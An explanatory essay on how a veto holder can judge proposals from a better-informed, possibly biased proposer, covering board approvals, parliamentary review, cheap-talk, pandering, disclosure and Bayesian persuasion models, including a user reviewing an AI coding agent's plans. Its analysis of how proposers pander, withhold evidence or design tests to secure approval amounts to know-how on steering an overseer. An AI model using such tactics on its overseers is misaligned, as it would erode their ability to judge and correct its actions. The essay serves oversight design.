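# Whether a veto holder can judge proposals from a far better-informed proposer

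## What a veto holder knows and can do

A veto holder is a person or body that can accept or reject a proposal but cannot write or amend it. Examples include a company board considering management's plan to sell the company, a judge reviewing a warrant application, a legislature reviewing an expert agency's draft rule, and a person whose AI system asks permission to run a command. The proposer nearly always knows more about the proposal's effects than the veto holder does. If the veto holder rejects the proposal, the status quo stays in place. The company is not sold, the old rule remains in force, or the command does not run. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have all studied what a veto holder can achieve when she could not have written the proposal herself and may not be able to tell whether it is any good.

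### Three vetoes in practice

The best-known example of a board saying yes too easily is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Van Gorkom, chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, called a board meeting and announced for the first time that he had found a possible buyer. The directors approved the sale after two hours, relying solely on his account of the deal, according to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law journal comment on the case. They discussed whether the deal could go through, but Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* points out that nobody asked how much the company was worth. The court found the directors grossly negligent for approving the merger agreement "sight unseen", as *Proceduralism* (2023), a history of Delaware company law, puts it, and held them personally liable, which almost never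 happens to directors. A second Open Casebook entry describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay for a lack of care. The entry adds that the state legislature soon allowed companies to rule out such damages in their charters, and says it is doubtful that a court would impose liability on the same facts today.

The British Parliament is in a similar position when ministers make law under powers that an Act of Parliament gives them. It can approve or refuse the resulting instruments but, except in rare cases, cannot amend them. About a quarter need a vote of approval, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. The rest mostly become law unless one of the Houses votes them down, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons last failed to approve an instrument that needed its vote in 1978, and last struck down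 one that did not in 1979. This is partly because MPs must accept or reject the whole instrument, and the official report *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* notes that they are reluctant to reject one when most of it worries nobody. The government, which writes the instruments, also controls the Commons timetable. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted over 800 instruments in the 2019–21 session that would become law unless voted down. MPs asked to debate 13 of them and got debates on eight, five of those after the 40 days had run out.

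The newest example is the user of an AI agent. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code for a user, can present a plan for approval before it starts. In its manual mode, it also asks permission for individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans and 3% of the permission prompts. The difference does not prove that users read plans more carefully, because most of the prompts probably concern routine commands. Anthropic does suspect, however, that many users approve commands by reflex.

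None of the three fits the definition perfectly. A board can dismiss the chief executive, and a user who dislikes a plan can tell the agent what to change. Parliament comes closest to being able only to approve or reject when it considers an instrument it cannot amend.

### Where the veto sits in a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the performance of the people responsible). The veto is part of ratification. The same people usually initiate and implement, and the paper calls these two steps "decision management". It calls ratification and monitoring "decision control". At Trans Union, Van Gorkom initiated the sale and the board ratified it. In Claude Code,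 the agent both writes the plan and executes it, which leaves the user with ratification and whatever monitoring she has time for.

Their explanation for this division starts from specific information, which is detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. In a large organisation this knowledge is spread among people at every level, so it is more efficient to let those people propose and carry out decisions. But they don't bear most of the financial consequences and may serve their own interests if nobody checks them, so somebody else ratifies and monitors their decisions. On this account, the veto holder should be expected to know less than the proposer, because if she already knew as much, the organisation could have let her write the proposal. In small firms where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, the division brings little benefit, and the people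 who make the decisions usually own the firm and pay for their own mistakes.

Fama and Jensen support this by showing that the same division exists in large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits. They reason that forms of organisation that handle the problem badly die out. If so, ratification must do more good than harm on the whole. But the argument does not show how often a given board refuses proposals, or whether it refuses the right ones.

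A proposal may also face more than one veto. In large corporations, shareholders generally keep the right to vote on mergers, the choice of auditor and new issues of stock. A merger that the board has ratified therefore still needs the approval of shareholders, who know even less than the directors do.

### Two gaps

The proposer and the veto holder can differ in what they know and in what they want. The proposer's bias is the distance between what he wants and what she would want if she knew the same facts. Unequal knowledge or bias alone does limited harm.

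If the proposer knows far more than the veto holder but wants exactly what she wants, she can approve everything he sends and lose only from his honest mistakes. If she knows as much as he does but he wants something else, she can refuse any proposal that would leave her worse off than the status quo. She may still miss improvements, because she cannot write proposals herself and he may never send the one she would like best. The problem arises when she cannot see a proposal's effects and he also has reasons to send her harmful ones, because the harmful proposals then look much like the good ones.

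The American counterpart to the British procedure suggests how much it can matter that a proposer and a veto holder want different things. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress strike down a federal agency's rule by a joint resolution, which the president must sign. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports that Congress used it once before 2017, 16 times in 2017, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025. These bursts follow a change of president, when a new Congress gets a fresh period to review rules from the end of the previous administration. Congress probably did not understand agency rules so much better in 2025 than a year earlier, but it was now reviewing rules made under a different president.

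### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how the gap in knowledge and the gap in aims interact. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, she will hold back, leaving him with real authority. The pattern can repeat at every level of a company. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

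In the model a superior and a subordinate look for a project. She learns what every project would pay with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree. If she is informed she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his suggestion. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she can expect

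*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Her expected payoff falls short of *B*, the most she could get, by the sum of two losses. The first, (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*)*B*, comes from cases where neither of them knows anything. The second, (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − α)*B*, comes from cases where he knows, she doesn't, and he chooses what he prefers. The second loss is zero if she is always informed (*E* = 1) or if their interests fully align (α = 1).

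The superior in this model has more than a veto, since she can choose a project of her own once she is informed. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. When she is uninformed, approving his proposal is therefore at least as good for her as refusing it, and her formal authority is worth nothing to her. They acknowledge in a footnote that this follows from the assumption, and for a veto holder the footnote may matter more than the model. If one project would lose her money and the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it once he shows it to her, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his proposal is not the losing one. She still may not get her favourite among the remaining projects, but her right to refuse lets her obtain information that she could not have found herself.

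Real authority also shifts toward the subordinate when the superior has too many matters to look into or too little time for each. In a version of the model where delay is harmful, the superior investigates less thoroughly when the project has a shorter useful life, and she approves without checking if their interests agree closely enough. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve if they wait for the documents before getting involved. The Trans Union directors had no chance to get involved earlier, because they first heard of the sale at the meeting where they approved it. These results are theoretical, and Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure and that systematic evidence on it is scarce.

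### Rubber stamps and the two errors

Aghion and Tirole say that a superior "rubber-stamps" whenever she goes along with a suggestion because she is uninformed. For a veto holder, it is more useful to define a rubber stamp more strictly, as an approval she would have given whatever was proposed. The superior who insists on proof that a project is not the losing one knows very little, but her approval is not a rubber stamp, because she would have rejected a losing project. An approval can also depend on some features of a proposal and not on others. The Trans Union directors considered whether the deal was feasible, so they might have turned down an unworkable one, but nothing they did could have distinguished a fair price from a poor one.

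A veto holder can err by approving a bad proposal or refusing a good one. Refusing everything avoids the first error and approving everything avoids the second, so a perfect record on one means little without the record on the other. The two errors also rarely do equal harm.

In an invented example, 97 of 100 proposals are good and worth +1 each to the veto holder, and the other 3 are harmful and worth −10 each. Refusing a proposal leaves the status quo, worth 0. She gets 97 − 30 = 67 if she approves everything and 0 if she refuses everything. A perfect reviewer, who approves only the good proposals, gets 97.

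A veto holder who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones should approve them all if enough of them are good. Let *p* be the share of good proposals and *L* the loss from a bad one, with the gain from a good one set at 1. Approving every proposal then yields an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* per proposal, which is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If 97% of proposals are good, *L* would have to exceed about 32 before refusing them all became the better policy.

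The 30 points between 67 and 97 are the most that judging can add in this example. How much there is to gain depends heavily on the mix:

| Harmful proposals in 100 | Approve all | Refuse all | Perfect review | Most that judging can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 0 | 99 | 10 |
| 3 | 67 | 0 | 97 | 30 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 90 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | −230 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Judging individual proposals is most valuable near the threshold where a veto holder who cannot tell them apart would be almost indifferent between approving everything and vetoing everything. When nearly all proposals are good, or a great many are bad, one of these blanket policies already achieves much of what judging could.

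Real reviewers catch some bad proposals and turn away some good ones. If *c* is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer refuses (her catch rate) and *f* is the share of good ones that she wrongly refuses, her total in the example is 67 + 30*c* − 97*f*. If she catches two of the three harmful proposals and wrongly refuses five good ones, she gets 82. If she catches all three but refuses 31 good ones, she gets 66, which is worse than approving everything. Refusing at random, perhaps to seem vigilant, also lowers her total, to about 60 if she refuses a tenth of all proposals. Even perfect review gains only 30 points over 100 proposals, so a full review is not worth doing if the effort it takes is worth more than 0.3 points per proposal.

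The arithmetic above is for a fixed mix of proposals, but a proposer may change what he sends once he knows how she reviews. Aghion and Tirole emphasise that a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. They conclude that a firm does best to keep its superiors somewhat overloaded, as a credible promise not to interfere too much. If perfect review cut the flow of good proposals from 97 to 60, the veto holder would get 60 points, less than the 67 she would get by approving everything. They contrast this with situations where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. There, more checking makes people behave better, and less checking presumably makes them behave worse. If blanket approval raised the number of harmful proposals from 3 in 100 to 10, her 67 points would become a loss of 10.

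## Working out what the proposer's recommendation is worth

A veto holder often has little to go on except what the proposer tells her. The Trans Union directors had only Van Gorkom's account of the sale. Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Ignoring every word because the speaker wants something from her is understandable, but it usually goes too far. A simple model can be used to calculate how much she can learn.

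### How a costless message can carry information

The model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender observes a number, the state θ, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose θ is the right budget for a project, in millions of dollars. Before she hears from the sender, the receiver thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She then sets a budget *a* and loses (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The sender prefers a budget of θ + *b* and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)². The receiver knows *b*, which is his bias. Unlike a veto holder, she can set any budget she likes.

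The veto holder cannot rely on exact figures from the proposer. If *b* is 0.1 and she takes his figure at face value, he will claim 0.1 more than the project needs and get his favourite budget. If she subtracts 0.1 from every claim, he will add 0.2, and so on without end. Vague claims can still be credible. Suppose he can say only "small" or "large", and she grants 0.15 for a small project and 0.65 for a large one. If the project needs 0.2, he would like 0.3. Saying "large" would get him 0.35 too much and saying "small" would leave him 0.15 short, so he truthfully says "small".

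Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, with the receiver drawing correct inferences from the sender's behaviour. Their proof contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* without changing the theorem.

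The boundaries between the intervals follow from the sender's indifference. Call them θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, starting at 0 and ending at 1. When she learns that the state lies between two neighbouring boundaries, her best choice is the midpoint. A sender whose state is exactly at the boundary θₙ must like the midpoint below and the midpoint above equally well, or senders close to the boundary would switch messages. His ideal budget, θₙ + *b*, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, simplifies this condition to

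θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *x*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The intervals get longer towards the top because the proposer is biased upwards. The veto holder can therefore take a modest request fairly literally, but she learns less from a large one.

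With *b* = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so his message can convey at most two. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and the midpoints are the budgets of 0.15 and 0.65 from before. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) work through the same case in *Noisy talk* and find that the receiver's expected loss is 37/1200, or about 0.031. With no information, she would set the budget at 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. His message therefore removes a little over 60% of her expected loss, even though she knows he wants more than she does. But if she let him set the budget, he would always overspend by 0.1, and she would lose only 0.01.

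Even two intervals are possible only if 4*b* < 1, so the veto holder learns nothing from the proposer's recommendation once the bias *b* reaches 0.25, a quarter of the range she is uncertain about.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals | Her loss if she hears advice and decides | Her loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
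| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Letting the proposer decide is better than hearing his advice in every row except the last. The ranking reverses at a bias of about 0.29, by which point his advice no longer conveys any information.

These are best cases because, as Wolitzky notes, there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the sender's messages have nothing to do with the state and the receiver ignores them. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium, and both sides do prefer it. The sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus *b*², so he also does worse when she ignores him.

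The limits also depend on the sender being able to lie without penalty. Blume and colleagues describe work by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which the sender is penalized for lying or some receivers are credulous. The sender can then reveal everything if the range of states is unbounded. A director whom shareholders can sue for misleading the board, or an official who has to face the same committee next year, isn't engaged in pure cheap talk.

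### Advice, a veto or delegation

Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, compares the arrangements by what the less informed party can put in place of a proposal she dislikes. The proposal is only advice if she can replace it with anything, and she has delegated the decision if she can't replace it at all. A veto lets her replace it with one fixed alternative, the status quo.

In the budget example, *b* is still 0.1 and the status quo is a budget of 0. If the project needs 0.05, the proposer wants 0.15, but the veto holder would rather spend nothing, because 0 is closer to 0.05 than 0.15 is. If his proposals revealed the exact need, she would refuse every project that needs less than 0.1. He therefore has a reason to make small projects hard to tell apart.

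In one equilibrium, he proposes 0.1 when the need is below 0.1, 0.3 when it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and exactly what he wants when it is above 0.2. She approves all of these proposals but would refuse others, such as 0.2. So she never refuses anything in this equilibrium, yet her veto still affects what he proposes, because he knows which proposals she would turn down.

With the veto, her expected loss is 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0100 from delegating. The veto lowers her average loss from 0.0100 to 0.0033 when the need is below 0.1, but when the need is between 0.1 and 0.2, the inflated proposal of 0.3 raises her average loss to 0.0233. When all needs are equally likely, the harm is twice the benefit.

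Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion more generally. A principal (the party with the right to decide) does better to delegate than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes her worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict is extreme. His comparison used the most informative veto equilibrium then known. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, later proved that none is more informative, which strengthens his result.

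Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found the opposite. In his model, a veto works better than delegation, however much the two parties' preferences diverge, if it makes the agent drop poor projects he would otherwise have carried out and if poor projects are likely enough. Counting refusals would miss this benefit, because the agent never proposes those projects.

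Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement to how likely the different states are. Another suggested explanation is that the status quo is high in Dessein's model and low in Marino's, but they show that Dessein's result reverses even with his own high status quo once the probabilities change. The budget example also reverses if needs below 0.1 become more than twice as common as needs between 0.1 and 0.2, but stay evenly spread within each band. The same proposals and approvals still form an equilibrium, and the veto now beats delegation. A veto holder deciding whether her veto is worth keeping should therefore ask how many of the proposer's projects she would reject if she knew everything he knows.

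The recommendation's worth also depends on what the proposer chooses to learn. In Crawford and Sobel's model the sender already knows the state, whereas in Deimen and Szalay (2017) the expert decides what to find out about both his own best action and the decision-maker's. He learns only what is best for him if she delegates the decision, but if he has to persuade her, he may gather information that is equally useful to both of them, because she would discount anything else. In those cases, advice works better than delegation.

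### Choosing the status quo

Mylovanov shows that a principal can do better with a veto than by delegating if she chooses what happens when she refuses. In the budget example, she would set the default at 1 − *b* = 0.9. The proposer then proposes what he wants for needs up to 0.8, and 0.9 for anything larger. If he proposes 0.6, she works out that the need is 0.5 and approves, because a refusal would leave her with 0.9. He gains nothing by proposing 0.95, because she would refuse and the budget would be 0.9. The default therefore caps the budget at 0.9, and her expected loss falls to 0.0087.

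More generally, Mylovanov proves that under certain conditions a veto with the right default can reproduce any outcome other arrangements could achieve. The natural default is the most extreme decision allowed by the arrangement it reproduces. If the veto holder could choose among several fallbacks after refusing, she would overrule the proposer too often, he would respond by revealing less, and both would be worse off.

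Most veto holders inherit the status quo and cannot change it. A default that grants 0.9 million whenever she says no is also an odd choice for a cautious person. But a legislature can sometimes set the default. Mylovanov cites a 2006 appropriations act in which the US Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors, but withheld $160 million of it until congressional committees approved a spending plan. If the committees refused, the department would still have $180 million.

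### Why a legislature might give up the right to amend

A committee that drafts a bill usually knows more about it than the full chamber does. Under a closed rule, the chamber can pass or reject the bill but cannot amend it, which makes the chamber a veto holder. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that a chamber can benefit from adopting this rule, because a committee that expects the chamber to rewrite its work has less reason to put its knowledge into the bill.

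In the budget example, a chamber that can rewrite the bill is like a receiver who hears advice and then decides, and it loses 0.031. Under the closed rule, with a status quo of 0, it loses 0.0107. The chamber then accepts the committee's bias on most bills, but the bills reflect much more of what the committee knows.

The size of the benefit depends on which equilibrium the two sides settle into. Lubensky and Schmidbauer explain that Gilligan and Krehbiel studied a simple one, while Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a more complicated one in which the proposer conveys more information, and that the two pairs reached conflicting results about whether a proposer conveys more when facing a veto than when giving plain advice. Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is the most informative possible, but real legislators may not find it. Lubensky and Schmidbauer mention a 2016 experiment by Battaglini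 and others, with several senders, that gave some support to the simpler equilibrium.

Legislatures may also use the closed rule for reasons unrelated to information. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, quote Doran (2010), who calls it "a critical component of managerial power" in the House of Representatives. Leaders who want to control the floor might keep the rule even if committees knew no more than other members.

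### When the answer can only be yes or no

A budget can be any size, so a receiver who can rewrite it will always cut the proposer's request slightly. A decision on a warrant or a merger is often a yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) model this case in *Accept or Reject?* and find that advice is exactly as good as delegation when the proposer's bias is small, and better when it is large.

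Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. If the veto holder approves it, a good project is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth −3. Refusing gives her 0, so she would refuse if she knew nothing more. The proposer sees a signal *s* between 0 and 1, with probability density 2*s* if the project is good and 2(1 − *s*) if it is bad. If she could see the signal herself, she would approve at 0.75 or above and gain 0.125 per project on average. A proposer who shares her payoffs but gets an extra 1 from every good project she approves will recommend approval at 0.6 or above. She can't tell the signals between 0.6 and 0.75 from the better ones, but she follows his recommendation because doing so still gains her 0.08 per project on average.

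The veto holder's gain from the proposer's recommendation falls to zero when his extra benefit from approval reaches 2. Above 2, she ignores him and refuses every project. If she instead delegated the decision to a proposer with an extra benefit of 3, she would lose about 0.08 per project. When his extra benefit is small, advice and delegation give her the same result because she must approve or refuse each project as a whole. He can mislead her only by recommending a project she would be better off refusing, and she can only follow his recommendation or ignore it.

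The principal has even more reason to keep the decision when she has some information of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues find that she then does better to hear the agent's recommendation and decide herself than to look at her own information and let him decide the doubtful cases. Hearing him also works better than a vote in which both must say yes, because in such a vote he can be less careful, expecting her to stop bad proposals.

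### Proposers who always want approval

Some proposers want approval whatever the facts are, so a veto holder learns nothing from their recommendation alone. Hu and Lei give an example with a policy maker and a political adviser. A mild policy suits one situation and an aggressive policy suits the other, and the two situations are equally likely. The policy maker gets 1 from a suitable policy, −3 from an unsuitable one, and 0 from the status quo. The adviser knows which situation they are in, but in either one he gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one, and 0 from the status quo.

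If the policy maker approved everything, the adviser would always propose the aggressive policy, and the policy maker would lose 1 on average. Instead, the policy maker can announce in advance that he will always approve the mild policy but refuse the aggressive policy half the time. The adviser then expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal and has no reason to lie. If the adviser proposes the suitable policy, the policy maker gets 0.75 on average.

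This commitment is hard to keep. Once an honest adviser proposes the aggressive policy, the policy maker would rather approve it than toss a coin, and if he does, the adviser goes back to always proposing it. Wolitzky analyzes the same game without the advance commitment and with payoffs on a different scale. In his equilibrium, when the mild policy would be right, the adviser still recommends the aggressive one a third of the time, which leaves the policy maker with a payoff of 1/3 on Hu and Lei's scale. Wolitzky also questions how robust such equilibria are, because they depend on the adviser varying his message with facts that he doesn't care about.

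A proposer who always wants approval may still rank his own proposals honestly. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller tells the buyer which is better, and he has no reason to lie because he only wants a sale. His advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

### Pandering

A proposer stops ranking options honestly when one already looks better than another. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2010) studies a decision-maker who can choose one of several projects or keep the status quo. She and the agent advising her get the same value from any project, so they agree about which is best, but the status quo is worth something to her and nothing to him. A university dean deciding whether to hire an economist is in this position, because the department wants the best candidate but would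 rather hire anyone than nobody.

In the paper's numerical example, project one is worth between 1/3 and 4/3, project two is worth between 0 and 1, and every value in each range is equally likely. Only the proposer knows the actual values. If he always recommends the better project, project one is worth 0.91 on average when he recommends it, and project two is worth 0.78. If the status quo is worth less than 0.78 to the veto holder, she accepts either recommendation, so he has no reason to mislead her.

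If the status quo is instead worth 0.8, she would still accept project one but would turn down an honest recommendation of project two. The agent knows this, so he recommends project one in some cases where project two is better. This makes his rarer recommendations of project two more convincing. In equilibrium he recommends project two only when it is worth at least 1.2 times as much as project one, and she accepts it five times out of six. With a status quo of 0.85, project two must be worth 1.65 times as much, and she accepts it about 61% of the time. Once the status quo is worth 0.86 or more, she always keeps it, whatever he recommends.

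So the agent pushes a project that both of them would like less, because it is easier to get approved. She knows this but cannot stop him by being sceptical, since her scepticism causes it. A better status quo can leave her worse off. As its value rises from 0.78 to 0.85, her expected payoff falls from about 0.88 to 0.86, because the agent distorts his advice more. Che and colleagues find that she would do better to let him choose, if she could commit to not overruling him. They add in a footnote that their results also hold, with minor qualifications, when the agent proposes a project and she can only accept or veto it.

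A related finding is that a weak-looking option is easier to accept when the proposer chose it over options that look stronger. A dean who can see the other applicants will trust a department that recommends a candidate from a little-known university over one from a famous university. A veto holder who sees only the chosen proposal lacks this information.

### What to ask about the proposer's interests

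The veto holder can start by asking what the proposer would lose if she refused. If he would lose a bonus or a year's work, she should expect him to oversell, and perhaps to pander. If a bad approval would hurt him as much as it would hurt her, she can take his recommendation much more literally. She can also ask whether he has ever advised against one of his own projects. If he never would, she cannot use his recommendation to tell good projects from bad ones, though his ranking of several projects might still be informative.

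How much his bias matters depends on how uncertain she is. The limit of 0.25 on the bias in Crawford and Sobel's model applies to a range of width 1, and it grows in proportion to the range. If she thinks a project needs between $2 million and $6 million, a proposer who wants to spend $400,000 more than she does can still tell her whether it is small or large. If he wants to spend $1 million more, she learns nothing from his figure. She rarely knows the exact bias, but its direction is often obvious, and that helps her decide which of his claims to believe. If he likes expensive projects, she has more reason to believe him when he recommends a cheap one.

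The veto holder should also ask what the proposer thinks she will accept, because a proposer who knows her standards can aim just above them. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) starts from an older model by Romer and Rosenthal in which the proposer knows her preferences exactly. If the status quo is 0, her ideal is 0.3 and his is 1, he proposes 0.6, which is no better for her than refusing. When he doesn't know what she wants, he risks a veto. Kartik and colleagues show that, under reasonable conditions, he then does best by letting her choose anything between the status quo and his own ideal, so she gets 0.3. Telling a proposer exactly where her limit lies can therefore leave her worse off, at least when he already knows the facts and is only guessing about her preferences.

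To find out whether he is pandering, she can ask what he would have proposed if he had not needed her approval, and which options he dropped along the way. He can lie about that too, but the rejected options often survive in drafts, minutes or other people's memories, so she may be able to check his answer.

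## Reading evidence that the proposer has selected

A proposer can often support his recommendation with evidence, such as an audit, a test result or a signed contract, that he can withhold but cannot forge. If the veto holder knows that he has such evidence and he doesn't show it, she can learn from that too.

### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in 1981 in which the speaker cannot lie but can leave things out. Suppose a supplier has a certificate that scores his product from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and a buyer pays him according to the score she expects. If she took silence to mean an average score of 50, every supplier with a higher score would show his certificate. The silent ones would then average 25, so once she realised this, every supplier above 25 would show his too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and so on, until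 only a supplier with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose it. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer learns every score, although no law requires disclosure.

The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists, the supplier can show it at no cost, and she can understand it, which he can prevent by making it complicated. If one supplier in four has no certificate, a supplier may be silent because he has nothing to show, and those who score below 33 then stay silent too. Half of the silent suppliers have no certificate, the other half are hiding a low score, and their average score is 33.

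Unravelling can also fail when the proposer cares only about getting approval. Suppose a veto holder would approve any product that scores at least 40. If every supplier stays silent, she expects a score of 50 and approves them all, so even a supplier with a score of 90 gains nothing by showing his certificate. If she instead refuses every silent supplier, those with 40 or more show their certificates, and those below 40 have nothing to show that would win approval. Measured against a status quo worth 40, her average gain per product rises from 10 to 18. A veto holder who would approve without evidence therefore has to insist on seeing it.

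Jin, Luca and Martin tested the argument in a laboratory game with one sender and one receiver (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average.

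In the certificate example, if a buyer always takes silence to mean that a product is worth 40, every supplier whose product is worth less can stay silent. She then pays these suppliers, on average, twice what their products are worth. Feedback could correct her, but many veto holders get little of it. A director may vote on one or two mergers in a career and never see the valuation that management left out. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

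### When the proposer designs the test

A proposer may also decide what evidence will exist, by choosing which study to fund or which trial to run. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that chooses which animal tests to perform first. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that choosing the test can greatly help a proposer even when he must report its result honestly and the listener knows exactly what the proposer is doing.

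Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor and a judge who both think 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

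A veto holder faces 100 proposals, 30 of them good, and approves any with at least a 0.5 probability of being good. Without a test she refuses everything and is right 70 times. With a perfect test she approves the 30 good ones and is always right. The proposer prefers a test that passes all 30 good proposals and also 30 of the 70 bad ones. A proposal that passes is good with probability 0.5, so she approves it, and the proposer gets 60 approvals instead of 30.

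She is right about the 30 good proposals she approves and the 40 bad ones she refuses. That makes 70 right decisions, the same as if she had refused everything without looking. With the test, she approves 30 good proposals she would otherwise have refused, but she also approves 30 bad ones.

Each of the veto holder's decisions is the best she can make given what she knows. When a proposal fails, she knows it is bad, because good ones never fail. When a proposal passes, she is indifferent between approving and refusing, because if she preferred to approve, the proposer could have let a few more bad proposals through. The model assumes that she approves when she is indifferent, but this hardly matters, because the proposer could let one or two fewer bad proposals through and she would then prefer to approve.

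A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how good the proposals are. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors designed every investigation to win as many convictions as possible, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so only 20% of all defendants were guilty. If every investigation instead revealed the truth, 40% were guilty.

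### How far the proposer can go

A graph shows where the 60% comes from. The horizontal axis is the veto holder's belief that a proposal is good, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the proposer's chance of approval. The line stays at 0 until her belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. Without a test her belief is 0.3, so his chance is 0.

A test replaces this one belief with several possible ones. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, must still be 0.3, because a rational person cannot expect evidence to raise or lower her belief on average. The proposer's test leaves her at 0 in 40% of cases and at 0.5 in the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any set of beliefs with the right weighted average, some test produces it.

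If a test leaves her at one of two beliefs, the proposer's average payoff lies on the straight line between those two points on the graph. The best he can do is given by the lowest concave curve that covers the graph, meaning one that never bends upward. This curve rises in a straight line from 0, at a belief of 0, to 1, at a belief of 0.5, and stays flat after that. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6, so that is his best average payoff when she starts at that belief. Economists call this method concavification.

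A test helps the proposer wherever the lid is higher than the graph. If 60 of the 100 proposals were good, the veto holder would approve them all without evidence, and a test could only hurt the proposer. So a veto holder who is known to be inclined to approve a proposer's proposals should expect him to volunteer little evidence.

### Setting a higher bar

The veto holder can change the test by changing what she will accept. If she commits to approving only proposals that are at least 80% likely to be good, the proposer still passes all 30 good proposals but can add only 7.5 bad ones, on average, because 30 out of 37.5 is 80%. She then approves 37.5 proposals and is right 92.5% of the time, counting both approvals and rejections.

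More generally, if a share *p* of proposals is good and her bar *b* is higher than *p*, he can get a share *p*/*b* approved. With 30 good proposals in 100, this gives:

| Her bar | Approved | Bad ones approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
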